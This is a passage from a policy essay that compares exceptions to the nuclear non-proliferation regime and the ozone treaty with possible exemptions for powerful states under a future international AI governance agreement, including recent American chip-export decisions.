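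Neither North Korea nor Iran got India's terms. North Korea never received the plant. The Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran in 2010, less than two years after India's waiver. In 2015 six governments accepted Iranian enrichment, but only under low limits and with much wider inspections than India allows. Both countries had also begun making their demands before the waiver.

Iran's record on the Protocol also suggests that India was not its main concern, because both times Iran stopped applying it, the cause was a dispute over Iran's own programme. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily until 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. It applied the Protocol again under the 2015 agreement and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had abandoned the agreement and restored sanctions.

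### Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Australia

Saudi Arabia wants to keep the option of enriching uranium. In 2009 its neighbour, the United Arab Emirates, gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its nuclear agreement with the United States, and American officials have used that agreement as a model. Saudi officials have resisted the same terms, citing the right to civil nuclear technology and the kingdom's own uranium deposits. The kingdom also has a military motive, as Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman indicated in 2018 when he said that it would develop a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

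Saudi leaders compare their country with Iran, a treaty member. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments announced that they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement. If Saudi Arabia won a right to enrich uranium, the United Arab Emirates could seek one too, because its own agreement with the United States lets it ask for new terms if another country in the region gets better ones.

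Saudi Arabia has accepted more inspection in one respect. According to the IAEA, in 2024 it gave up its small quantities protocol, which exempts states with very little nuclear material from most inspections. It would have lost the exemption anyway once it put fuel in its first research reactor.

South Korea has had an Additional Protocol since 2004 and runs one of the world's largest reactor fleets. Under its agreement with the United States, renewed in 2015, it needs American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium or reprocess the spent fuel. India received advance consent to reprocess while it stayed outside the treaty, but South Koreans more often point to Japan, a fellow ally and treaty member that has had such consent since 1988. South Korea's government says it needs a secure fuel supply and a way to deal with its growing store of spent fuel. Being able to enrich or reprocess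 could also let the country build nuclear weapons sooner. It faces North Korea's nuclear arsenal, and in polls most South Koreans regularly say they want their own.

In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. These decisions loosened American policy, and South Korea obtained them as a treaty member and an ally. The India deal may have made the old restrictions harder to defend, but Japan's terms and the threat from North Korea are enough to explain South Korea's demand.

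Four years earlier, in September 2021, the United States and Britain had done Australia a similar favour by agreeing to help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines, under a partnership known as AUKUS. Both countries' submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. The standard full-scope safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from routine safeguards for a non-explosive military use such as propulsion. Australia would be the first state to use this provision. It has said that the reactors will arrive sealed and that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for them.

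Australia has a good record. It signed the Protocol in 1997, on the first day any state did, and brought it into force that December. The provision is also open in principle to any non-nuclear-weapon state with full-scope safeguards, so Australia did not need a waiver. But a state without its own naval reactor needs a nuclear power willing to supply one, and the United States would not do so for most countries.

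China and Indonesia were among the states that raised concerns about the precedent. The 2024 draft recorded some members' view that such transfers posed "serious questions" under the treaty. Brazil objected that this passage contradicted the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Brazil has its own submarine to build, so it had a strong interest in keeping the option open for everyone.

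South Korea had wanted nuclear submarines for years before AUKUS, but Washington approved them only afterwards. AUKUS probably made the second approval easier, so this is a more convincing case of one exception helping another government than anything that happened inside the treaty because of the exception for India. AUKUS also counts against the idea that states gain nothing from joining the treaty, because the United States offered Australia, a member, naval reactors that it has never offered India. But that difference has more to do with alliances than with treaty membership, and a member without a powerful ally may find it no fairer than the exception for India.

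Most of these governments compared their terms with those of a rival or close neighbour: Pakistan with India, South Korea with Japan, Saudi Arabia with Iran, and Egypt with Israel. An exception probably does the most harm among the neighbours of the state that receives it.

### Three failed review conferences

Treaty members usually meet every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2005 conference failed in May, two months before Bush and Singh announced their deal. The next conference, in 2010, was the first after the waiver. A Norwegian diplomat had told Perkovich that some governments might be tempted to use it to express displeasure about India, but the members agreed on a plan of 64 actions. They have not agreed on a final document since.

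| Conference | Disputed text | Who disagreed | Connection with a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A plan for talks on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States, Britain and Canada refused the Arab proposal | Israel was the only state in the region outside the treaty |
| 2022 | References to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which Russia had occupied | Russia refused the text | None |
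| 2026 | A paragraph naming Iran | The United States insisted on it and Iran refused | Israel had joined the United States in striking Iran |

The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May in New York. The last draft stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran refused and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward for adoption.

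The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Iran's delegate complained in the closing session that two possessors of nuclear weapons had attacked his country. The American delegate called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator" and accused it of holding the other members hostage. Iran's complaint about the strikes is accurate, and Israel has never accepted the inspections that Iran was supposed to accept. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, so Iran was a poor example of a member that followed the rules and fared worse than a state outside the treaty.

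The draft might have failed even without that paragraph. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, writes that the president's last round of cuts left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it passed. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals and rely on them less. The deleted passages included those on a pause in making material for bombs, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals. A plan for the five to answer questions about their disarmament in open session was reduced to a private discussion at the next review.

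A paragraph on North Korea was dropped too. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted the conference to call on North Korea to give up its weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia answered "this issue is closed" and that Iran supported it. North Korea had by then sent troops and ammunition to help Russia in its war against Ukraine, and Russia was now protecting a useful partner from criticism, much as the United States had long protected Israel. Russia did this because of the war, not because of any precedent set by India. But if Russia keeps to this position, North Korea will have gained a form of tolerance by leaving the treaty.

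None of the three conferences broke down over India or Pakistan. Israel was central to the dispute in 2015 and part of the background in 2026. At least one of the five recognised powers was a direct party in all three disputes, and in 2022 Russia alone was enough to cause the breakdown. The tolerance of Israel has therefore done some lasting damage to the review process, but the conduct of the five powers has done more.

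The strikes have also revived talk in Iran of leaving the treaty. On 20 September 2026 lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to the board that runs parliament's business, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Its sponsor, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, said that after two attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. According to the Egyptian news site Veto (2026), another lawmaker, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that Iran would stay in the treaty on instructions from higher officials. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon.

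Iranian lawmakers were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a serious national demand. If Iran withdraws, the attacks will explain its decision much better than the India waiver.

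### Harm that would not show in the figures

South Asian Voices' *The U.S.-India Nuclear Deal Ten Years On* argues that the deal did little harm. It did not unravel the treaty, as American opponents had predicted it would, or set off an arms race in Asia on the scale they feared. The most serious proliferation problem at the time, North Korea, predated the deal. A Council on Foreign Relations report, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, went further and counted India as "inside" the non-proliferation tent.

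Critics see a weaker regime even though no state has left it. World Politics Review's *India's Latest IAEA Deal Too Little, Too Late to Undo NPT Damage* says the deal struck a significant blow to the regime. The best version of this argument is that, because of the deal, members refused duties they would otherwise have accepted. A government that would have signed the Protocol without the deal looks the same in the statistics as one that never meant to sign, but inspectors would have less access in that country than if it had signed.

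This could be true, but no one could disprove it if every commitment that members didn't make counted as evidence. Testing it requires a particular duty that members were close to accepting before the deal. Perkovich's unnamed state may be one example. Bush's 2004 proposal to require the Protocol from all buyers is a better one, because the United States, the most powerful supplier, backed it. Brazil's resistance might have defeated the proposal anyway. But from July 2005 the United States was asking the same suppliers to relax their rules for India, and it could hardly press them as hard to tighten the rules for everyone else.

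## How the terms of an exception shape its effects

Nixon and Meir settled Israel's exception in private, the nuclear suppliers published India's, and Congress made one of Pakistan's exceptions depend on a yearly certification. China said its reactor sales to Pakistan needed no new exception. These choices affected what each holdout gave in return and whether anyone could later withdraw the exception.

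| Case | Public or secret | Named state or general criterion | What the holdout paid | When it paid | What ends it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: American tolerance since 1969 | Secret | Named state | No test, no announcement | Continuously | An Israeli test or announcement, or a new American policy | Israel or the United States |
| India: suppliers' waiver of 2008 | Public | Named state | Inspections at eight home-built reactors, closure of CIRUS, a limited Additional Protocol | Mostly after the waiver, from 2009 to 2014 | A decision by the suppliers; no event ends it automatically | All the suppliers together, though each can stop its own sales |
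| Pakistan: American waivers in the 1980s and 2001 | Public laws, secret evidence | Named state | Help in Afghanistan, and nuclear promises that it partly broke | While the United States needed the help | From 1985, a missing yearly certificate; no nuclear condition in 2001 | The president or Congress |
| Pakistan: Chinese reactors since 2010 | Public sales under a vaguely described old agreement | General criterion, stretched to fit one buyer | The price of the reactors, with Chinese loans, and safeguards on them | Reactor by reactor | Nothing in practice | China or Pakistan |

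In each case the holdout had a patron with a strategic reason to make the exception, such as the war in Afghanistan or a rivalry with China or India. The patron was usually also the government best able to enforce the terms, but enforcing them would have damaged the strategic effort the exception was meant to support. This is probably the main reason the means of revoking the exceptions were weak or went unused.

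A renewal date makes an exception easier to end, but only if the government that renews it is willing to let it lapse. Pakistan's exception of the 1980s, the only one that has ended, required a yearly certificate, and an American president could end it alone by not signing. Presidents kept signing while the Afghan war lasted. India's waiver continues unless 48 governments agree to revoke it.

Only India let inspectors into plants that it had built itself and could have kept closed. Inspectors also visit the reactors that China sold to Pakistan, but China had to require that as a condition of sale. India opened its reactors after it received the waiver, when the suppliers had already given up most of their leverage. It probably kept its promise to open them because a reactor could use imported uranium only once it was under safeguards. India also committed to buying American reactors but has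 not done so. No similar benefit depended on that purchase, though the liability law and the cost were also obstacles.

The suppliers could also have offered India less. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2011, Goldschmidt argued that India should have received less cooperation than treaty members without nuclear weapons do. He would have let India buy the safest reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing technology. He complained that the American agreement instead gave India fuel assurances that no such member had ever been offered. A permanently smaller benefit has a practical advantage over a threat to revoke, because nobody has to agree to impose it later.

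### How the ozone treaty treats outsiders

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had rules for countries outside it (non-parties) from the start. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required parties to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. The ban also covers listed products that contain the chemicals. Parties may not subsidise exports to non-parties of technology for making the chemicals, but they may still help non-parties recycle the chemicals or develop substitutes.

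*Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (Hibbs, 2016) reports that American officials considered a similar approach to nuclear trade in July 1974, two months after India's first nuclear test. They thought about declaring that the United States would sign no more nuclear cooperation agreements with states outside the NPT, to give those states a reason to join. They also worried that favouring members would hinder safeguarded trade with countries that stayed out.

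Under the Montreal Protocol, a meeting of the parties can make an exception to allow trade with a non-party if it finds that the state fully complies with the protocol's limits on chemicals and has submitted the data to show it. The state must also comply with the trade article, which means refusing to trade with other non-parties. As first written, the exception in UNEP's *Article 4* let parties buy from such a state but did not mention selling to it, while the current version covers both.

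In 1992 the parties applied this clause to Colombia, which was in the process of joining the treaty. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* made the exception run from 1 January 1993, when the export ban took effect, until the treaty entered into force for Colombia. The decisions listed in UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* later applied the same clause to countries as different as Belgium, Tajikistan and Haiti. Those countries needed it because the treaty counts a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted.

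The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule worked much like this clause, because it let states outside the NPT buy reactors if they accepted full-scope safeguards. The group's waiver for India dropped that condition. The ozone treaty has no such exception for a state that stays outside it and keeps doing what it restricts.

Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay the first controls by ten years if its annual use of the original chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined or at any time before 1 January 1999. A country using the delay could not let its consumption rise above that level, but a per-person limit still allowed large countries a high total. India had more than 800 million people in 1990, so its limit would have exceeded 240,000 tonnes a year.

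As the members added chemicals to the treaty, they granted new delays, each with its own timetable. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which replaced some of the original chemicals, developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 and cut it by 67.5 percent by 2025. They must stop using them in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment. The delay came with a promise of money and technology. If a developing country cannot comply because this help was inadequate, it can notify the other members, and the treaty's non-compliance procedure pauses until they have considered its case.

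The original treaty made an exception for a powerful state too. The Soviet Union had already planned new factories, so negotiators let industrial countries count production from factories under construction or contract before the treaty was signed. But a country had to finish the factories by the end of 1990, and the extra production could not push its consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person. China's exception for its reactor sales to Pakistan also rests on old commitments, but it has no completion date and no limit on the number of reactors.

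These rules would be hard to copy for nuclear weapons. Countries could replace the ozone chemicals, and no government thought its survival depended on them. Governments that build nuclear arsenals often believe they need them to survive, and India could comply fully with the NPT only by disarming. As a compromise, Hibbs proposes that members of the suppliers' group set a benchmark for each factor they consider in admitting a candidate. A candidate that fell short of a benchmark could compensate by offering a commitment, but it would stay out if it lacked an essential factor that no commitment could replace. Members could then take account of India's circumstances while holding Pakistan to the same benchmarks.

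### The theory of escape clauses

Political scientists have mostly studied exceptions that treaty members write for themselves. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, define an escape clause as a provision that lets a country suspend a concession without breaking or leaving the agreement. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, had one for industries that suffered serious injury from imports.

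Their model has two identical countries that trade with each other over many periods. Each would gain for a while by protecting its own market when the other does not, but both do better if they cooperate. In every period, political pressure for protection rises or falls unpredictably in each country. Before trade begins, the two governments agree on a penalty, *k*, for using the escape clause. Each government then compares the penalty with *B*, its gain from protecting its market in that period:

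- If *B* is less than *k*, the government keeps its market open.
- If *B* is at least *k*, it protects its market, pays the penalty and returns to cooperation in the next period.
- If the governments set *k* above a limit, *K*, which depends on the value of future cooperation, the clause is too expensive to use. A government under enough pressure will then cheat, and cooperation breaks down.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a low penalty for using an escape clause produces a stable agreement with many escapes, while a very high penalty produces a rigid agreement that eventually collapses. Governments therefore choose a moderate penalty. Rosendorff and Milner cite the GATT as evidence that the penalty affects how often governments use an exception. A government that used the GATT's escape clause had to compensate the exporting countries or face retaliation, and governments used the clause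 only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping rules, which carried a lighter penalty, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses widen participation, because governments will promise more if they can get relief in a crisis. They cite several scholars who think many countries would not have signed the GATT without its safeguards. That is plausible but hard to check, because it is a judgement about what governments would have done without them.

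Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, finds that 19 percent of a sample of international agreements have escape clauses and 70 percent let members withdraw. She argues that the details of these provisions, such as whether a state needs approval before it can escape, stop governments from abusing them.

Requiring countries to justify their use of an exception can also prevent abuse. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc showing that compensation under the GATT clause had come to play only a trivial role. Governments came to rely on justification instead. A country had to prove that its circumstances met set criteria, and others could challenge its claim, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

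### Do the nuclear cases fit?

The nuclear exceptions are poor examples of escape clauses, which give members temporary relief. Israel and India were outsiders, and their exceptions were open-ended. In the trade model, each government tolerates the other's use of an escape clause because it may need the clause itself one day. Egypt and Brazil had no such reason to tolerate India's waiver, because they could never use it.

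Compensation for the nuclear exceptions also did not go to the countries they harmed. Under the GATT, a government that escaped its obligations compensated the countries it had harmed. Pakistan instead helped the United States, which had granted its exception, in Afghanistan, and India owed Pakistan nothing for the waiver India received. The closest thing to compensation was the resolution on the Middle East that Arab states obtained in 1995, which its sponsors have not carried out.

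Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties such as the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly lacked escape clauses. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. In the nuclear case, a simpler reason may be that a country that builds a bomb during a temporary escape still has it when the escape ends.

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) describes escape clauses as a way to keep unusual cases separate from ordinary ones. India's waiver formally did this, since it named one country and left the general rule in place. The paper also describes the NPT's offer of civil nuclear technology as a side payment to states that gave up nuclear weapons. India received much of that benefit while keeping its weapons, so limiting the waiver to one country did not protect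 the part of the bargain that members cared about.

The nuclear cases do fit the theory's prediction that governments use an exception less when it is harder to obtain. The United States needed three years, an act of Congress and the consent of every supplier to get India its waiver, and no government has obtained another. China could have asked for one for Pakistan, but it was much easier to claim that an old agreement covered the sales, and China has now used that claim for five reactors. Few countries could ever have sought a waiver, so the evidence is thin. Still, it resembles what happened in trade, where governments avoided the demanding escape clause when an easier route was available.

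Trade negotiators responded in the 1990s by banning "voluntary" export restraints, deals in which exporters agreed to limit their own sales. They also made the formal escape clause easier to use by suspending the right to retaliate for three years. The nuclear suppliers changed only the formal route when they exempted India. They could also have narrowed the exception for old contracts, for example by publishing a list of each supplier's unfinished deals. China would then have found it harder to add reactors later, although it could also have blocked the change.

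Requiring a justification would have worked badly in the suppliers' group as it stands. The group has no panel to judge whether China's old agreement covers a new reactor, and any consensus on the question has to include China. Domestic institutions sometimes demanded much more than the suppliers did, as when Congress required a certificate for Pakistan and wrote the Hyde Act's conditions for India. Helfer describes a similar pattern in human rights treaties. Democracies with strong courts tend to suspend rights for a stated period and explain what they are doing, while governments with weak courts often renew their suspensions year after year with little explanation. If that is right, an exception's terms will restrain a patron best when the patron's own legislature or courts can enforce them.

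The evidence that exceptions widen participation is mixed. India accepted wider inspections in return for the waiver, but none of the exceptions brought a holdout into the NPT. The ozone treaty, with its delay, did bring in holdouts. China and India had refused to sign until richer countries offered financial and technical help, and both joined in the early 1990s.

### Would a powerful state accept a real price?

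A state that can walk away may reject an exception with demanding terms, leaving members with no inspections at all. Members may therefore do better to accept a small concession than to hold out for a large one. India, for example, would not accept a waiver that ended automatically if it tested a weapon. Koremenos, in *(Re)discovering the continent*, expects strong states to demand special rights, such as extra votes or inspections that apply only to others, before they take on most of the work of an agreement. The five nuclear-weapon states obtained similar privileges under the NPT.

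India made real concessions when it was short of uranium and the suppliers' rule prevented almost everyone from selling it any. Pakistan conceded much less for its Chinese reactors because it needed only one willing seller. A state's concessions seem to depend less on its general power than on whether it can get the same benefit elsewhere. India even accepted a condition on nuclear testing from Japan in 2016, although it covered only Japan's own trade.

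It also helps to decide early what a state must give in return for an exception. Rosendorff and Milner compare the governments in their model to people choosing rules before they know who will gain from them. A government that doubts it will need an exception has little reason to make the terms lenient, and may want demanding terms to restrain others. By 2008 everyone knew that the exception was for India, and the largest suppliers, which expected to profit from it, had a reason to keep its terms lenient.

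## Whether exempting powerful states would weaken an AI regime

No AI regime exists yet, so no government can seek an exemption from one. The nearest thing to a plan is the Manchester Compact, which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should also do good, in medicine for example, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

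The announcement sets no conditions for joining, so a government could accept all four guardrails as principles without changing much and would have no reason to ask for special terms. It might have a reason if the third guardrail became a duty to admit outside inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Once a standard specifies which developers and data centres inspectors may visit, some governments will want their own exempted.

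### Who would ask for special terms

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham needs both countries. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he has offered Britain as an honest broker, but in that role Britain cannot make either country accept inspection.

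We can only guess what exceptions the United States and China would ask for, though earlier treaties give some hints. The United States once rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). AI companies also have trade secrets to protect. Britain kept the right to withdraw nuclear plants from inspection for national security reasons. The two countries would therefore most likely ask to keep military and intelligence computing closed to inspectors, and to have their own officials inspect their companies. China might also ask for extra time to comply, which developing countries got under the ozone treaty, because immediate limits could preserve an American lead.

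Smaller states could also ask for an exemption if they host enough data centres or matter enough to one of the leading states. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an obvious candidate. In 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement to import hundreds of thousands of AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

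### Founders or holdouts

India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside a treaty that stronger states had already written. The United States and China would help write an AI agreement, and either could probably prevent a useful one by refusing to take part. That makes them more like the five nuclear-weapon states, which kept their arsenals under the NPT, chose which civilian plants to open to inspectors and got a veto over amendments. Any special terms for the United States and China would probably be in the agreement's main text from the start.

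But an AI agreement might not survive privileges that the NPT could. The NPT's main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and it could do that while five countries kept theirs. An AI agreement with a similar purpose, such as keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists, could also tolerate privileges for the leading developers. Burnham, however, wants humans to keep control of AI, and he warned about systems that improve themselves without human direction. The leading developers would probably build those systems first, so an agreement on control that exempted them would leave out the newest and least tested systems.

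Powerful states can also receive privileges that do not reduce inspection. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the agency's general conference elects the other 22. An AI agency could likewise give the United States and China permanent seats and still inspect their developers. The two countries could use those seats to weaken the rules. Russia, for example, has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, where every member must consent. But blocking updates would do less damage than an exemption, because the old rules would still apply to the states that most need regulating.

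Smaller states such as the UAE would be more like the nuclear holdouts. The UAE could not stop an AI agreement by staying out, and it would need a patron to get lighter terms, as India needed the United States and Pakistan needed China.

### What AI writers take from the nuclear record

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, mostly from early attempts at international control, the IAEA, arms races and safety regulation. The review does not discuss India, Israel or Pakistan, but several of the works bear on exemptions.

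Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They also concluded that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This could be an argument for giving lighter terms to whichever major power is behind. But they also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. If they are right, an exemption could persuade a reluctant state to sign without getting it to accept any restraint.

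Two proposals borrow more directly from nuclear policy. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict non-participants' access to chips and other inputs. Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use, and share its benefits. Hatz notes that a club of advanced states could widen the gap between its members and everyone else, and critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

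That complaint concerns states that cannot join. The nuclear holdouts present a different problem, because they chose not to join and some of them got the benefits anyway. "Chips for Peace" depends on members continuing to deny chips to outsiders. The nuclear suppliers had a similar rule for sixteen years, then exempted India after their most powerful member wanted an exception for strategic reasons.

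Many critics reject the nuclear comparison because AI has uses across the economy, private companies develop most of it, and governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that the comparison is still useful where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail if copied for AI. Tolerating a state that refuses to join may be one of those policies.

### Exceptions to the American chip rules

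The United States already makes exceptions to its own export controls on AI chips. The controls exist mainly to keep advanced computing from China, so an exception does not show that a government would relax a safety rule. But chips are probably the most attractive benefit an AI regime could offer its members, and if the United States gives them to a state beforehand, the regime has less to bargain with.

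In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered licensing system for AI chips worldwide. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the meantime it made separate arrangements for individual countries.

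The arrangement with the UAE is the closest parallel to India's waiver. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a favoured group of NATO countries and other allies, which allowed the UAE's government and approved companies to import AI chips without a licence. Freifeld reports that the UAE was the only country in the group that belonged to none of the multilateral export control regimes, and that Israel and Saudi Arabia were not in the group. The UAE was the first Arab state to get this status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The department gave reasons unrelated to how the chips would be used: the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth more than $1 trillion.

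The decision also took away a chance for officials to object. Officials had disagreed over licences for the Emirati company G42, partly because it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official said the new rules left no room for that debate inside the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had acted despite reports of technology leaking to China. She also said that an Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump crypto company. Whether or not her claim is true, an exception for one named country makes such suspicions hard to answer, because the government has no general standard to point to.

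China's exception turned out differently. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from January 2026 officials reviewed each application separately, and the chips incurred a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China.

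Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) adds that the buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the official in charge of the controls had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

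Most of these chips may never have arrived. The licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). China's government wants to rely less on American technology and restricted H200 imports. By November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

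India opened eight reactors to inspection when it was desperate for uranium. China is deliberately reducing its need for American chips, and the less it needs them, the less inspection it is likely to accept in exchange.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while the UAE, which belongs to no such group, had gained licence-free access four months earlier. Other governments could reasonably conclude that being useful to Washington matters more than joining the regimes it supports.

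The new rule handles old deals better than the nuclear suppliers did. China has relied on old agreements for more than fifteen years to sell reactors to Pakistan. Under the new rule, data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue, or they may face export restrictions later.

### Who can withhold chips

India could seek uranium and reactors from many countries, and Pakistan needed only China. The supply of advanced AI chips is much more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's H200 chips, and American export rules also cover many advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

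The United States could therefore demand inspections from most countries as a condition of selling them chips, without first winning over dozens of other suppliers. It could exempt a friendly state just as easily. Bush needed 44 other governments to agree to India's waiver, and a few of them delayed it and obtained some changes, whereas the Commerce Department changed the UAE's status by publishing a rule.

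Nobody has similar power over the United States. Taiwan makes the chips but relies on American support for its security, so it is unlikely to withhold them. The United States is therefore the country best able to enforce an AI regime, but it could also refuse the regime's terms more easily than any other country.

### How fast capability would spread

A nuclear exemption takes effect slowly. India's arsenal has grown by about seven warheads a year, and the warheads stay in India. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a large set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on chips, but they concede that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. If an exempted state trained a dangerous model in a closed data centre and someone stole it, the model could soon be running in many countries.

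A. Q. Khan's network is the nearest nuclear parallel to the theft of a model's weights, but its customers still had to build and run centrifuge plants, which takes years and gives inspectors something to find. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it.

An exempted state's lead might not last long either. Ord studied the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies got through its very heavy security. He expects rival AI teams to stay close behind a leader even if the leader's security is just as heavy. He uses this to argue against leaving safety work until the last moment, but it also weakens the case for exempting a state because it seems responsible. Others would soon have much the same capability, and some might be less careful.

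AI hardware also changes so quickly that a fixed list of inspected sites would become obsolete. India announced its separation plan in 2006 and opened the last of the eight reactors to inspectors in 2014. Over eight years, a state could replace nearly all of its AI chips and put the new ones at sites that were not on the original list. An AI exemption would therefore have to list the sites closed to inspectors and leave all others open, including any built later. India's agreement instead lists the inspected sites, and India decides whether each new reactor is civilian and so belongs on the list.

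### Telling civil from military computing

India could separate its civilian plants from its military ones because nuclear material can be in only one place at a time. Inspectors can count fuel rods and notice if any are missing. But a data centre can process hospital records in the morning and train a weapons system at night, and a visiting inspector might see no difference.

Hickey studied the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. He argues that AI agreements will need technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Baker is more hopeful and thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Counting them also shows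 only how much computing power a state has, not how the state uses it.

Customers can also rent computing from another country. Under the American rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply chips above a set amount of computing for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will serve companies headquartered in China. The rule counts linked data centres together if they work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. An AI regime would need a similar rule, or an exempted state could run its closed projects on rented machines inside countries that had accepted inspection.

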